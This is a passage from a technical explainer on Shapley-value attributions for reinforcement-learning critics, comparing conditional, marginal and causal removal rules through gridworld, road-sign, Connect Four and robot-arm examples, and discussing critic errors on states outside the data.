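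If we fill in zeros instead of means, the formula $7 + y$ gives a baseline of 7, which is lower than the value of any square the agent visits. The attribution to $y$ in state 1 becomes $8 - 7 = +1$, so the bottom row now appears to raise the estimate. Beechey and colleagues point out that a network can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless its training included such inputs.

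### Training one network on incomplete states

A placeholder is easier to defend when a network has learned what it stands for. An analyst can train a second network $g$, called a surrogate, to reproduce the critic's full output from incomplete states, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{C}}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(\hat V^\pi(S) - g(S_{\mathcal{C}}))^2\bigr]$$

A single network can learn to predict the critic's outputs from states sampled from the occupancy distribution, with features hidden at random. For each coalition, the function that minimises the expected squared error is the average of the critic's outputs, conditional on the features in the coalition. One network can therefore replace $2^n$ retrained ones, and it avoids the bootstrapping error because its targets are the critic's outputs for complete states.

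Covert and colleagues give several conditions for this to work. Either the placeholder must be a value that never occurs in the data, or the network must receive a separate list of the hidden features. Beechey and Şimşek also use a value that never occurs in the data in their approximation for reinforcement learning. The choice of hidden features must not depend on the state, since otherwise it would reveal something about the missing values. Hiding each feature with probability one half works poorly when there are many features, because almost every training example has about half of them missing. Covert and colleagues instead draw the number of known features first and then choose which ones.

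Of several removal rules tested on census data with 12 features, the surrogate gave explanations that were closest on average to those from models trained separately for every subset of features, although it occasionally made large errors. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that, with finite data, a sufficiently flexible surrogate reproduces the average output over recorded examples that match the known features. If a robot's position is recorded to six decimal places, a single coordinate will usually match only one recorded state. The surrogate could then output the full estimate for that state from one coordinate, as if the others carried no further information. Strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its data, may prevent this.

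### Connect Four with hidden colours

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained the agent itself on incomplete states. It played Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. They hid the colours of pieces but not their positions, so the agent could always tell which moves were legal. On every turn of self-play, the program drew a random fraction between zero and a fixed maximum and hid the colours of that share of the pieces. One agent trained with a maximum of 50%, another with 100%, and a third always saw every colour.

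The researchers then tested the agents, with all colours visible, in 1,000 games against each of three versions of a program that simulates many possible continuations before each move. They also counted how often each agent's preferred move matched the move played in a game between two perfect solvers.

| Most colours hidden in training | Win rate against 500 simulations | Against 1,000 | Against 2,000 | Optimal moves matched, out of 41 |
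|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| 50% | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| 100% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training on hidden colours made the agents considerably weaker. Because the 50% agent is a different player from the one trained on full information, an explanation of its decisions may not hold for the stronger agent.

Wäldchen and colleagues define one characteristic function for the network's policy output and another for its value output. Their experiments use only the policy output, specifically the probability of the move that the agent would choose with all colours visible. The results are therefore evidence about masked training as a removal rule, and only indirectly about explanations of value functions. The value output would also be harder to interpret because it was trained on games with hidden colours. Even for a fully visible board, it predicts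 the result for an agent that will not see all the colours on later turns.

The researchers tested the explanations on 500 positions in which the 50% agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. They treated the three pieces that the move completes as the correct explanation. In at least 75% of positions, at least two of these pieces were among the three with the highest Shapley values. The test used partial Shapley values, which count a piece's contribution only when at least half of the colours are already known, so that the agent never faces more unknown colours than it did in training.

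Including the smaller coalitions made the results worse for both agents trained on hidden colours. When more than half of the colours were hidden, the 100% agent's policy became essentially random on many boards, even though it had trained with that many hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the best move is poorly defined when so little is known, and that the training did too little to push the policy towards equal probabilities.

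They also held a tournament between explanation methods. Before each move, a method selected which half of the colours to show to the 50% agent, which then played. Each pair of methods met in 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The three best methods did about equally well: DeepShap, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks; guided backpropagation, which traces a modified gradient back to the inputs; and a search for small sets of pieces that preserve the agent's decision. Ordinary gradients and two related methods were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last. DeepShap and guided backpropagation also found the pieces behind winning moves much more often than the partial Shapley values, which have the firmer theoretical basis.

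Such rankings depend on how the test hides information. Covert and colleagues scored explanations of the digit classifier by deleting the most important pixels first and measuring how much the classifier's error grew. When they set deleted pixels to zero, Shapley values based on zeros scored 10.3 and those based on a surrogate scored 4.4. When they used the surrogate to handle deleted pixels, those scores fell to 0.5 and 3.2. The Connect Four tournament is fairer in one respect, because its player had trained with hidden colours. But it rewards methods for passing useful information to that player, which isn't quite the same as explaining a move the player has already chosen.

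Beechey and colleagues object that limiting the number of hidden features defeats the purpose of Shapley values, because a feature's importance may only appear once enough others are missing. An example from Wäldchen and colleagues' own appendix supports this objection. Suppose there are ten pieces, and the payoff is 1 if the colours of at least five are known and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley value of each piece is 0.1, but the partial values are all zero because no piece changes the payoff once five others are known. They therefore add up to 0 instead of 1, which violates efficiency, although they still satisfy linearity, symmetry and nullity.

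The objection is correct for the 50% agent but does not rule out masked training in general. The 100% agent accepts every coalition, and its weakness was the quality of its outputs. Wäldchen and colleagues propose Q-learning, which trains action values by bootstrapping, as a possible remedy. Even when almost nothing is known, there is a sensible value estimate, such as an even chance of winning. This is encouraging for explanations of critics, but the column in Gridworld-A shows that bootstrapping from incomplete states can settle on 8 when the correct average is 8.5.

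### Averaging over other states

An analyst can also leave the critic as it is and average its outputs over states that the agent visits. The marginal expectation keeps the known features of $s$ and takes all the unknown ones from another visited state $s'$:

$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}}, S_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\hat V^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}}, s'_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})$$

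This is the default in SHAP. It shows how the critic's output changes when someone overwrites part of its input, and a feature that the critic ignores always receives zero. However, the combined state may be impossible. In the example of the car and the two road signs, keeping the arrow that points right and drawing a distance at random produces "right, 2 miles" half the time, a sign that doesn't exist. The payoff then depends on whatever the critic outputs for that sign.

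The prediction game uses the conditional expectation, which avoids such combinations because the only visited sign with an arrow pointing right reads 10 miles. In a large or continuous state space, however, few recorded states match exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the average with a surrogate or a model of the state distribution.

The table applies the rules to the value of going north in Gridworld-A. The $x$ coordinate receives zero in every row.

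| Removal rule | Baseline | Attribution to $y$, state 1 | Attribution to $y$, state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 8.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Marginal expectation | 8.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean of each coordinate | 8.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero for each coordinate | 7 | +1 | +2 |
| Critic retrained on complete returns | 8.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Critic retrained by bootstrapping | 8 | 0 | +1 |

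Every row satisfies all four Shapley axioms for its own payoffs. Four of the rows agree because this example is unusually simple. Its values are linear in the coordinates, and $x$ and $y$ are independent.

Covert and colleagues use probability theory to argue for conditional averaging. A prediction made without knowing the row should be a weighted average of the predictions for each possible row. The zero placeholder violates this requirement by giving 7 when every possible row gives either 8 or 9. They prove that, for any given distribution over states, the conditional expectation is the only rule that matches the full model and obeys the laws of probability. The proof does not determine which distribution to use. Even the zero placeholder meets both conditions for an observer who is certain that every unknown feature is zero.

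### The least-squares argument

Beechey and colleagues also justify the conditional expectation as the best guess at the critic's output under squared error. This justification relies on the two-part split of the error given earlier for the prediction game, which holds only if a third term vanishes. Let $u$ again be the conditional average, $g$ any other guess from the same features, and $e = \hat V^\pi(S) - u(S_{\mathcal{C}})$. The error of $g$ is $e + (u - g)$, so the third term in its mean square is the cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[e\,(u - g)]$.

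The difference $u - g$ is constant among states that share the same known features. The error $e$ averages to zero over those states because $u$ is the mean of the critic's outputs there, so the cross term is zero. In Gridworld-A with only $x$ known, guessing 8.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Guessing 8 gives 0.5, which is 0.25 plus the square of the difference of 0.5 between the guesses.

If the critic is exact, the conditional average is also the best guess at the return. Otherwise, the critic's errors carry over into the guess. For example, if the critic outputs 10 instead of the correct 9 in state 3, the payoff for knowing $x = 1$ rises to 9, while the average return in that column is still 8.5.

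The guess is best only on average over the states the agent visits. In state 1, a guess of 8 would have been exactly right. The argument concerns an observer who lacks some features, but Beechey and colleagues stress that the predicted return still assumes an agent that sees every feature when it acts.

The proof also doesn't establish that a payoff should be a guess about the critic's output. An engineer who suspects that a critic relies on a faulty sensor wants to know whether the critic uses that input. But learning the sensor's reading can change the best guess about the output even if the critic ignores the sensor, because the reading may be correlated with inputs that the critic does use.

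## Should unknown features be filled in conditionally or independently?

In Gridworld-A, conditional and marginal averaging give the same result because the two coordinates are independent. State features usually aren't independent. For instance, the joint angles of a robot arm determine where its gripper is. When features depend on each other, the two rules can divide the same estimate differently, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which one is right. The example of the car that passes two road signs is small but shows the whole disagreement.

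### Two signs and four combinations

In the example from Beechey and colleagues, the car passes a sign that reads "right, 10 miles" and then one that reads "left, 2 miles". The two states have values of 8 and 9, and the car visits them equally often, so the baseline is 8.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so conditional averaging gives each −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second.

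These numbers depend only on the critic's outputs for the two real signs. Marginal averaging also needs its outputs for two signs that do not exist. Let $a$ be the critic's output for "right, 2 miles" and $b$ its output for "left, 10 miles". At the first junction, an observer who knows only the direction has a payoff of $(8+a)/2$, because the distance is equally likely to come from either sign. For one who knows only the distance, the payoff is $(8+b)/2$. The attributions follow from the two orders in which the features can join:

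$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{8+a}{2} - 8.5\Bigr) + \tfrac12\Bigl(8 - \tfrac{8+b}{2}\Bigr) = -0.25 + \tfrac{a-b}{4}$$

$$\phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{8+b}{2} - 8.5\Bigr) + \tfrac12\Bigl(8 - \tfrac{8+a}{2}\Bigr) = -0.25 - \tfrac{a-b}{4}$$

They still add up to −0.5, but the split now depends on how the critic combines its inputs. The table shows three critics that all output 8 and 9 for the real signs.

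| The critic uses | $a$ | $b$ | Marginal: direction, distance | Conditional: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 9 | 8 | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Direction only | 8 | 9 | −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| The average of both | 8.5 | 8.5 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |

A critic that uses only distance has the same output for "right, 2 miles" and "left, 2 miles". Marginal averaging then gives direction no credit for the estimate, while conditional averaging gives it half the credit, even though the critic doesn't use direction.

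### Changing an input is an intervention

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's payoffs as conditional expectations, then approximated them with marginal expectations by assuming that the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal expectations are the correct payoffs, so attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately make it worse.

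Their argument uses the distinction between observing and intervening that Judea Pearl formalised in his work on causality. Someone who sees that a sign points right can infer that it probably also reads 10 miles, but someone who repaints the arrow learns nothing about the distance and does not change it. Pearl writes this intervention as $do(X = x)$, meaning that someone sets $X$ to $x$.

Janzing and colleagues apply this to the model's inputs and not to the world that the inputs describe. They treat the arrow on the road and the number that enters the network as two separate variables, which normally have the same value. An engineer can change the number and leave everything else alone. The network's inputs are the only causes of its output, so the effect of setting the inputs in $\mathcal{C}$ is

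$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}}, S_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the network's output. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, which is why many papers call it "interventional". The formula holds whatever the causal relations between the real features may be, so an analyst does not need to know them.

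The unknown features keep their correlations with one another. Some methods break these correlations too, by drawing each unknown feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this can change the baseline. For example, if two binary features are always equal and each is 1 half of the time, the average of their product is 0.5. Drawing them separately lowers that average to 0.25.

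Sundararajan and Najmi also explain how a method that satisfies nullity can still credit a feature the model never uses. Nullity requires zero credit only for players that never change the characteristic function. For the critic that uses only distance, learning the direction changes the conditional payoff from 8.5 to 8, so direction is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi propose a different axiom, Dummy, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never changes the model's output. Marginal averaging satisfies Dummy, but conditional averaging does not. In a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes, conditional averaging gave non-zero attributions to the seven of its ten features whose coefficients were zero.

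Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst includes as players. Suppose the two road signs differ in colour and the analyst adds colour as a third feature. Any one feature now identifies the junction, so each, including colour, receives $-0.5/3$, or about −0.17, even if the critic has no colour input. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received some of the credit previously assigned to the other four features.

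Recorded data can make the effect extreme. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose feature values each occur only once in the data. The first feature revealed identifies the record, so all features receive equal shares, whatever the model computes. Continuous measurements from a robot often meet this condition. The analyst can count nearby values as matches, but the attributions in the diabetes model changed with the width of the match. Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that width.

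Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and measured how far each attribution was from $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. Marginal averaging came closer, but this is weak evidence for it. As Chen and colleagues note, this quantity is the marginal Shapley value for a linear function, so the test assumes that marginal averaging is correct.

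Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional attributions violate linearity. In their example, a feature $y$ receives 22.5 in one function and 0 in another, but 13.25 in their sum. The discrepancy arises because they explain each function with only the feature it contains as a player. If both features are players in all three explanations, $y$ receives 11.25 and 2 in the two functions, which add up to 13.25. An analyst can therefore average the conditional attributions of several critics, as long as every explanation has the same players.

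### What a feature tells an observer

The case for conditional averaging instead treats a feature's contribution as the information it provides about the critic's estimate. Of the removal rules they catalogue, Covert and colleagues connect only this one with information theory. In the road-sign problem, an observer who knows neither feature guesses 8.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Knowing either feature reduces the error to zero, and knowing the other as well adds nothing, so conditional averaging credits the two equally.

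Frye and colleagues add that how a model uses its inputs can depend on arbitrary choices made in writing it. At the two junctions, the distance is 10 if the arrow points right and 2 if it points left, so an engineer could rewrite the critic that uses only distance to use only direction. Its output would stay the same for every real sign, but marginal averaging would now attribute the entire −0.5 to direction instead of distance. Conditional averaging gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data.

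Researchers demonstrated the problem with a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained the network further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex, until the marginal attribution to sex was zero. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, and conditional averaging gave similar attributions for both networks.

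Sundararajan and Najmi use nearly the same situation to argue for the opposite conclusion. They imagine an auditor who requires that a certain feature play no role in a model, and who would raise a false alarm if conditional averaging gave that feature credit. Frye and colleagues consider it an error to give the feature zero credit, because that hides a bias the model still has. Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor wants to know whether the model takes sex as an input, while Frye and colleagues' auditor wants to know whether its predictions vary with sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls this the indirect influence debate, a disagreement over whether a feature should count as an input to the model if changing it has no effect on the output.

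*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* offers one compromise, which is to revise the axiom. A feature must receive zero attribution only if changing it affects neither the model's output nor the probability of the data. Changing "right, 10 miles" to "left, 10 miles" turns a common sign into an impossible one, so direction can receive a nonzero attribution even when the critic's output doesn't depend on it.

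### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. They call marginal attributions "true to the model" because these describe what the model does with its inputs, and conditional attributions "true to the data" because these also reflect the correlations between features.

In the first test, a bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favours marginal averaging because it changes each input without adjusting the others, so it ignores links between features. For example, a real applicant who earned more might also borrow less.

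The second example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response from them, and trained a linear model that tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal averaging did. But marginal averaging did about as well when the researchers used a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the calculations for conditional averaging had taken six hours. Conditional averaging therefore did better partly because it corrected for the kind of model the researchers had first chosen.

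This division only partly fits critics, because "value function" can mean either the learned network or the quantity $V_\pi$ it approximates. $V_\pi$ is undefined for "right, 2 miles" if that state doesn't exist. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are properties of the network alone, so marginal attributions can explain a critic but not $V_\pi$. Conditional averaging needs only the two real states. If the critic is exact, its conditional attributions describe what can be learned about the expected return from each feature, and any other exact critic would have the same ones.

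This can be a serious limitation for an engineer who relies on one particular network. Suppose the camera misreads the arrow at the first junction and the critic receives "left, 10 miles". The critic that uses only distance still outputs the correct 8, while the one that uses only direction outputs 9. An engineer can see this difference in their marginal attributions before anything fails, but not in their conditional attributions, which are identical. The critic's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can also matter during training, since a changing policy may visit states that earlier policies never did.

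The data are also less fixed for a critic than for a model of drug response, because they depend on the policy. The arrow and the distance are correlated because this car, with this policy, passes these two signs. On another route, it might pass a sign marked "right, 2 miles". The direction would then no longer identify the first junction, and the conditional attributions would change even if the critic did not. Marginal attributions also depend on which states the policy visits, but a feature that the critic does not use has an attribution of zero under every policy.

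"True to the data" therefore means true to the states that one policy produces. Conditional averaging suits an observer who wants to know which readings predict that policy's return. Marginal averaging suits someone debugging the network, if its outputs for unvisited states are reliable enough to interpret. Neither rule shows whether two features are redundant. A split of −0.25 and −0.25 could come from two signs that carry the same information, or from two independent features that each lower the estimate by 0.25.

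### Do networks ever ignore an input?

Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional averaging, though their framework also accepts marginal payoffs. They give their reasons when discussing policies and refer back to them for predictions. They object that marginal averaging can combine features into states that do not exist, and that the outputs for such states have no clear interpretation. Its main advantage is that it guarantees a value of zero for unused features, but they say this matters little because learned models tend to use every available feature to some degree, and truly irrelevant features are rare outside contrived examples.

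They offer no measurements to support this claim. It is plausible for neural networks, because training rarely sets all of an input's weights to exactly zero. It is less true of models trained with a penalty that removes inputs, such as the diabetes model that used only three of its ten features.

Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't remove the disagreement. Let the critic be a weighted average of the direction-only and distance-only critics, with weight $w$ on direction. Then $a = 9 - w$ and $b = 8 + w$, and the marginal attributions at the first junction are

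$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = -\tfrac{w}{2} \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = -\tfrac{1-w}{2}$$

If $w$ is 0.02, marginal averaging gives −0.01 to direction and −0.49 to distance. The critic now uses every input, as Beechey and colleagues expect, and conditional averaging still gives −0.25 to each. With marginal averaging, a feature's attribution shrinks as the critic relies less on it, reaching zero when the critic ignores it.

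Their objection to impossible states is stronger, because in this example the marginal split depends entirely on $a$ and $b$. Beechey and colleagues (2023) also criticised earlier applications of SHAP to reinforcement learning for implicitly assuming that state features are independent. That criticism applies if the marginal expectation is meant to approximate the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues want the marginal expectation for its own sake, so they don't need to assume independence.

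The dispute remains unsettled. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, attributes the contradictory recommendations to the different assumptions each rule makes in place of missing causal information, and concludes that conditional averaging is fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard and addresses only how to estimate conditional values.

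*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the characteristic function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. Much like Chen and colleagues, it recommends marginal averaging for debugging and conditional averaging for measuring predictive importance. *Null importance* (2026) separates causal relevance from association and from usefulness for prediction, and defines a feature as causally null if no intervention on it changes the distribution of the response. For the output of the distance-only critic, the direction input is causally null, even though the arrow on the road predicts that output perfectly. Such definitions make it easier to state which question an attribution answers, but they do not make either question more important.

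### Intervening on the road instead of the network

The word "interventional" can mislead, because marginal averaging intervenes on the network's inputs and ignores what would happen if someone changed the real feature. Repainting an arrow does not change the distance to the destination, but bending a robot's elbow does move its gripper. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use a characteristic function that includes such consequences:

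$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(S) \mid do(S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}})\bigr]$$

The formula resembles that of Janzing and colleagues, but here the intervention applies to features in the world, so the unknown features take the values they would have after it. A feature's attribution then combines a direct effect, from changing the model's input while the distribution of the unknown features stays the same, and an indirect effect, from the changes the feature causes in those unknown features. Marginal averaging captures only direct effects.

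Heskes and colleagues motivate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Marginal averaging gives identical explanations for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C. Yet 13°C is cold for autumn and warm for winter, and people usually explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. Season affects temperature, so their method gives season some of the credit for the prediction.

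Conditional averaging would also credit the season, but it would do the same if the causation were reversed. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce the same correlation between two features: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, a third variable causes both, or each affects the other. Conditional attributions are the same in all four. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) states the underlying rule that setting a variable has the same effect on the others as observing it only if nothing else in the system causes that variable.

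At the two junctions, direction and distance have a common cause, the location of the sign. Repainting the arrow would not change the distance, so the causal and marginal attributions are equal. Now suppose the signs are electronic, and an operator sets the arrow before the sign looks up the matching distance. Setting the arrow to "right" makes the sign display 10 miles, but taping a different number over the display does not change the arrow. For a critic that uses only distance, the causal payoffs are 8.5 with no features and 8 for every other coalition, so each feature receives −0.25, which for direction is entirely an indirect effect.

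| Rule | Critic uses distance only: direction, distance | Critic uses direction only: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Marginal | 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Causal, location determines both | 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Causal, arrow determines distance | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5, 0 |
| Arrow always joins first | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 |

The last row uses a method from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which keeps conditional averaging but counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. All of the credit then goes to the root cause. The method gives up the symmetry axiom, and Heskes and colleagues show that its results can depend on a causal link of zero strength. For example, suppose a model has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ. When the output is 1, each feature normally receives 1/4.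 If the analyst declares that the first precedes the second, their shares become 0 and 1/2, although neither affects the other.

Causal Shapley values do not avoid impossible states. Taping "10 miles" over the distance on a sign that points left creates the same combination that marginal averaging would have used. Causal Shapley values also require causal knowledge, though Heskes and colleagues' practical version needs only a partial ordering of the features. In reinforcement learning, many features of a state are correlated because they share causes in earlier states and actions. If that is the only reason for the correlation, the causal values equal the marginal ones. They differ when one feature determines another within the same time step.

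### A robot arm and a lever

In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a robot arm to move a lever. Some of the state features were correlated, so they questioned whether SHAP's assumption of independence made its attributions less accurate. A follow-up, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021), compared KernelSHAP, which uses marginal averaging, with a version of SHAP based on the method of Heskes and colleagues.

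The agent had to move the lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. It observed eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four actions moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper. The researchers trained the agent in two simulators with DDPG, which trains a policy network and a critic network, and then ran it on the real arm. They explained the policy network's actions, so their results are not direct evidence about value estimates.

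For the causal method, they placed the target angle first in the ordering, followed by the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle. They recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and examined three moments: pushing the lever with the gripper closed, grasping it, and pulling it.

The causal method generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the two distances. While the arm was pulling the lever, the distances accounted for over half of the total size of KernelSHAP's attributions for three of the four actions. Remman and colleagues consider the causal version closer to human intuition, because the agent controls the joints directly and the joints determine where the gripper is.

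At the moment of grasping, however, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the least credit of any feature. The researchers found this curious, since the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suspect that the method passed some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the ordering.

The software also required them to declare causal links they didn't believe in. The target angle affects none of the other features, but it still needed a place in the ordering. The method gave the target angle about the same attribution as KernelSHAP, which suggests that the method found no indirect effect for this feature. The joint angles also had to precede the gripper opening, although they do not necessarily influence it.

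The study covers only three moments from one robot and has no known correct answer to compare against, so it can't establish which attributions are more accurate. The shift of credit towards the joints is also partly a result of placing them early in the ordering. Still, the study shows that the choice of rule can change which features appear most important on a real machine. An analyst who repeated the comparison for the robot's critic would also have to decide whether to treat the action as a player, because that critic takes both the state and the action as inputs. If the action is a player, it belongs last in the ordering, since the policy computes it from the other eight features.

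## What happens when the value function is asked about states that never occur?

Marginal averaging evaluates the critic on composite states, which mix the features of two visited states. Some composites never occur, like the two road signs for which the critic outputs $a$ and $b$. Whether such outputs can be right or wrong depends on why the states never occur.

### Three kinds of off-manifold state

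Some combinations of feature values have no meaning in the environment. For example, a robot arm can't have one set of joint angles and a gripper position that belongs to another. The critic still outputs a number for such a combination, but the environment has no rule for what would happen next, so there is no return to average and no true value to compare the output with.

Other states are valid even though no play can lead to them. In chess, one can set up a board where White has eight pawns and two bishops on light squares. White starts with one such bishop and could gain another only by promoting a pawn, so this position can't arise in a game. The rules still determine the legal moves from it, so a policy that can choose a move there has an expected return, which an engineer could measure by starting games from that board.

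A state may also be reachable but never visited under a particular policy. An agent that always starts in the left column of Gridworld-A and goes north never enters the right column, although it could. The states there still have true values, which the engineer can measure by placing the agent in them. However, $V_\pi$ depends on what the policy does in those states, and the policy was not trained there. A state's true value under the policy can therefore be much lower than the value of acting well from it.

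The same feature values can fall into different categories in different environments. If no junction has a "right, 2 miles" sign, that combination has no value. If such a sign stands one move from the destination, on a road the car never takes, the combination has a value of 9 for a car that obeys the sign.

### Why critics are exposed

A critic learns only from transitions in its training data. All states share the network's weights, so each update also shifts the outputs for states that never appear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a network can assign high values to such inputs without any signal to correct it.

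A model of wine quality has this weakness too, but a critic can also learn from its own mistakes. In Q-learning, the training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s', a')$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the maximum can select an action that never appears in the data for state $s'$ because the network overestimates its value. The update then carries the overestimate back to the previous state.

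The problem is most severe in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates by acting. The economics survey describes experiments from 2019 in which standard algorithms trained this way performed worse than the mediocre agent that had produced the data, and more data widened the gap. Algorithms such as BCQ, BEAR and CQL followed in 2019 and 2020, and much of the later work still concerns actions missing from the data.

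Composite states raise the same question about states, and the closest evidence comes from Sims, Lu and colleagues' *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They studied methods that learn a simulator from recorded data and then train the agent on short simulated sequences. The agent can reach some states only on the last step of a sequence. Training uses the values of these states in its targets but never updates them, which the researchers call "bootstrapping from the void".

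When the simulator was replaced with the true dynamics to rule out simulator errors, the existing methods failed completely on most tasks. Rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to explain the critic's outputs, but they stayed below 10. In a simple environment, correcting the values of the neglected states was enough to solve the problem. An engineer would notice values this extreme, but milder errors in a critic that works well are harder to notice because they may never affect the agent's behaviour.

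*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes part of the problem to ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data. If the estimate is rising at the edge of the data, it tends to keep rising. On four benchmark datasets, the recorded actions had an average size between 0.62 and 0.84 of the maximum, while the actions that the critic rated highest averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. The paper also trains a network to predict distance from the origin, using points inside a small disc, and finds very high outputs outside the disc. This is weaker evidence of error, since the true distance also grows there.

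The paper's remedy includes training the critic to output the lowest possible return for actions far outside the permitted range. *SMAC* (2026) describes a related approach, pessimism, which explicitly lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. Both make it safer to act on the critic, but some of its outputs then reflect an engineer's precautions rather than forecasts of return. If an analyst treats the action as a player in the Shapley calculation, marginal attributions can partly describe those precautions.

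*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links unfamiliar actions to greater uncertainty and larger estimation errors, which accumulate during training. *MAD-TD* (2024) reports a related problem in agents that collect their own data and update their critics many times for each new observation. It identifies wrong generalisation to actions that the current policy would choose but has not tried as a major cause of instability. Adding a small amount of simulated data for those actions made learning more stable.

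Go provides an example with reachable states. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, trains by playing against itself, and its network estimates the probability of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit it. One opponent lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. That opponent lost to human amateurs. Since KataGo's search relies on its value estimates, these blunders suggest that the estimates were badly wrong in legal positions that self-play had not covered well.

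Extrapolation doesn't always fail. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly accurate values for unseen actions that lie between recorded ones or close to them. It uses a training method designed for this purpose, which smooths each unseen action's value towards those of its recorded neighbours. Composite states may not get this kind of guarantee, because the combination of features can lie far from all the data even when each feature is within its observed range. On a plot of direction against distance, the two real signs are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the points between them form its diagonal. The two impossible signs are the other corners, so they don't lie between the real ones.

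### A large explanation for a small difference

Suppose that the critic is exact for the real signs but outputs $a = 29$ for "right, 2 miles" and $b = -11$ for "left, 10 miles". The marginal attributions at the first junction are

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = -0.25 + \frac{29 - (-11)}{4} = +9.75$$

$$\phi_{\text{distance}} = -0.25 - \frac{29 - (-11)}{4} = -10.25$$

The estimate of 8 is only 0.5 below the baseline of 8.5, yet the explanation shows two very large influences that almost cancel. The attributions for the two dice discussed earlier also nearly cancelled, but one of those dice really was good and the other really was bad. Here, both large numbers come from signs that don't exist. Checking efficiency doesn't reveal the mistake, because the attributions still add up to $-0.5$.

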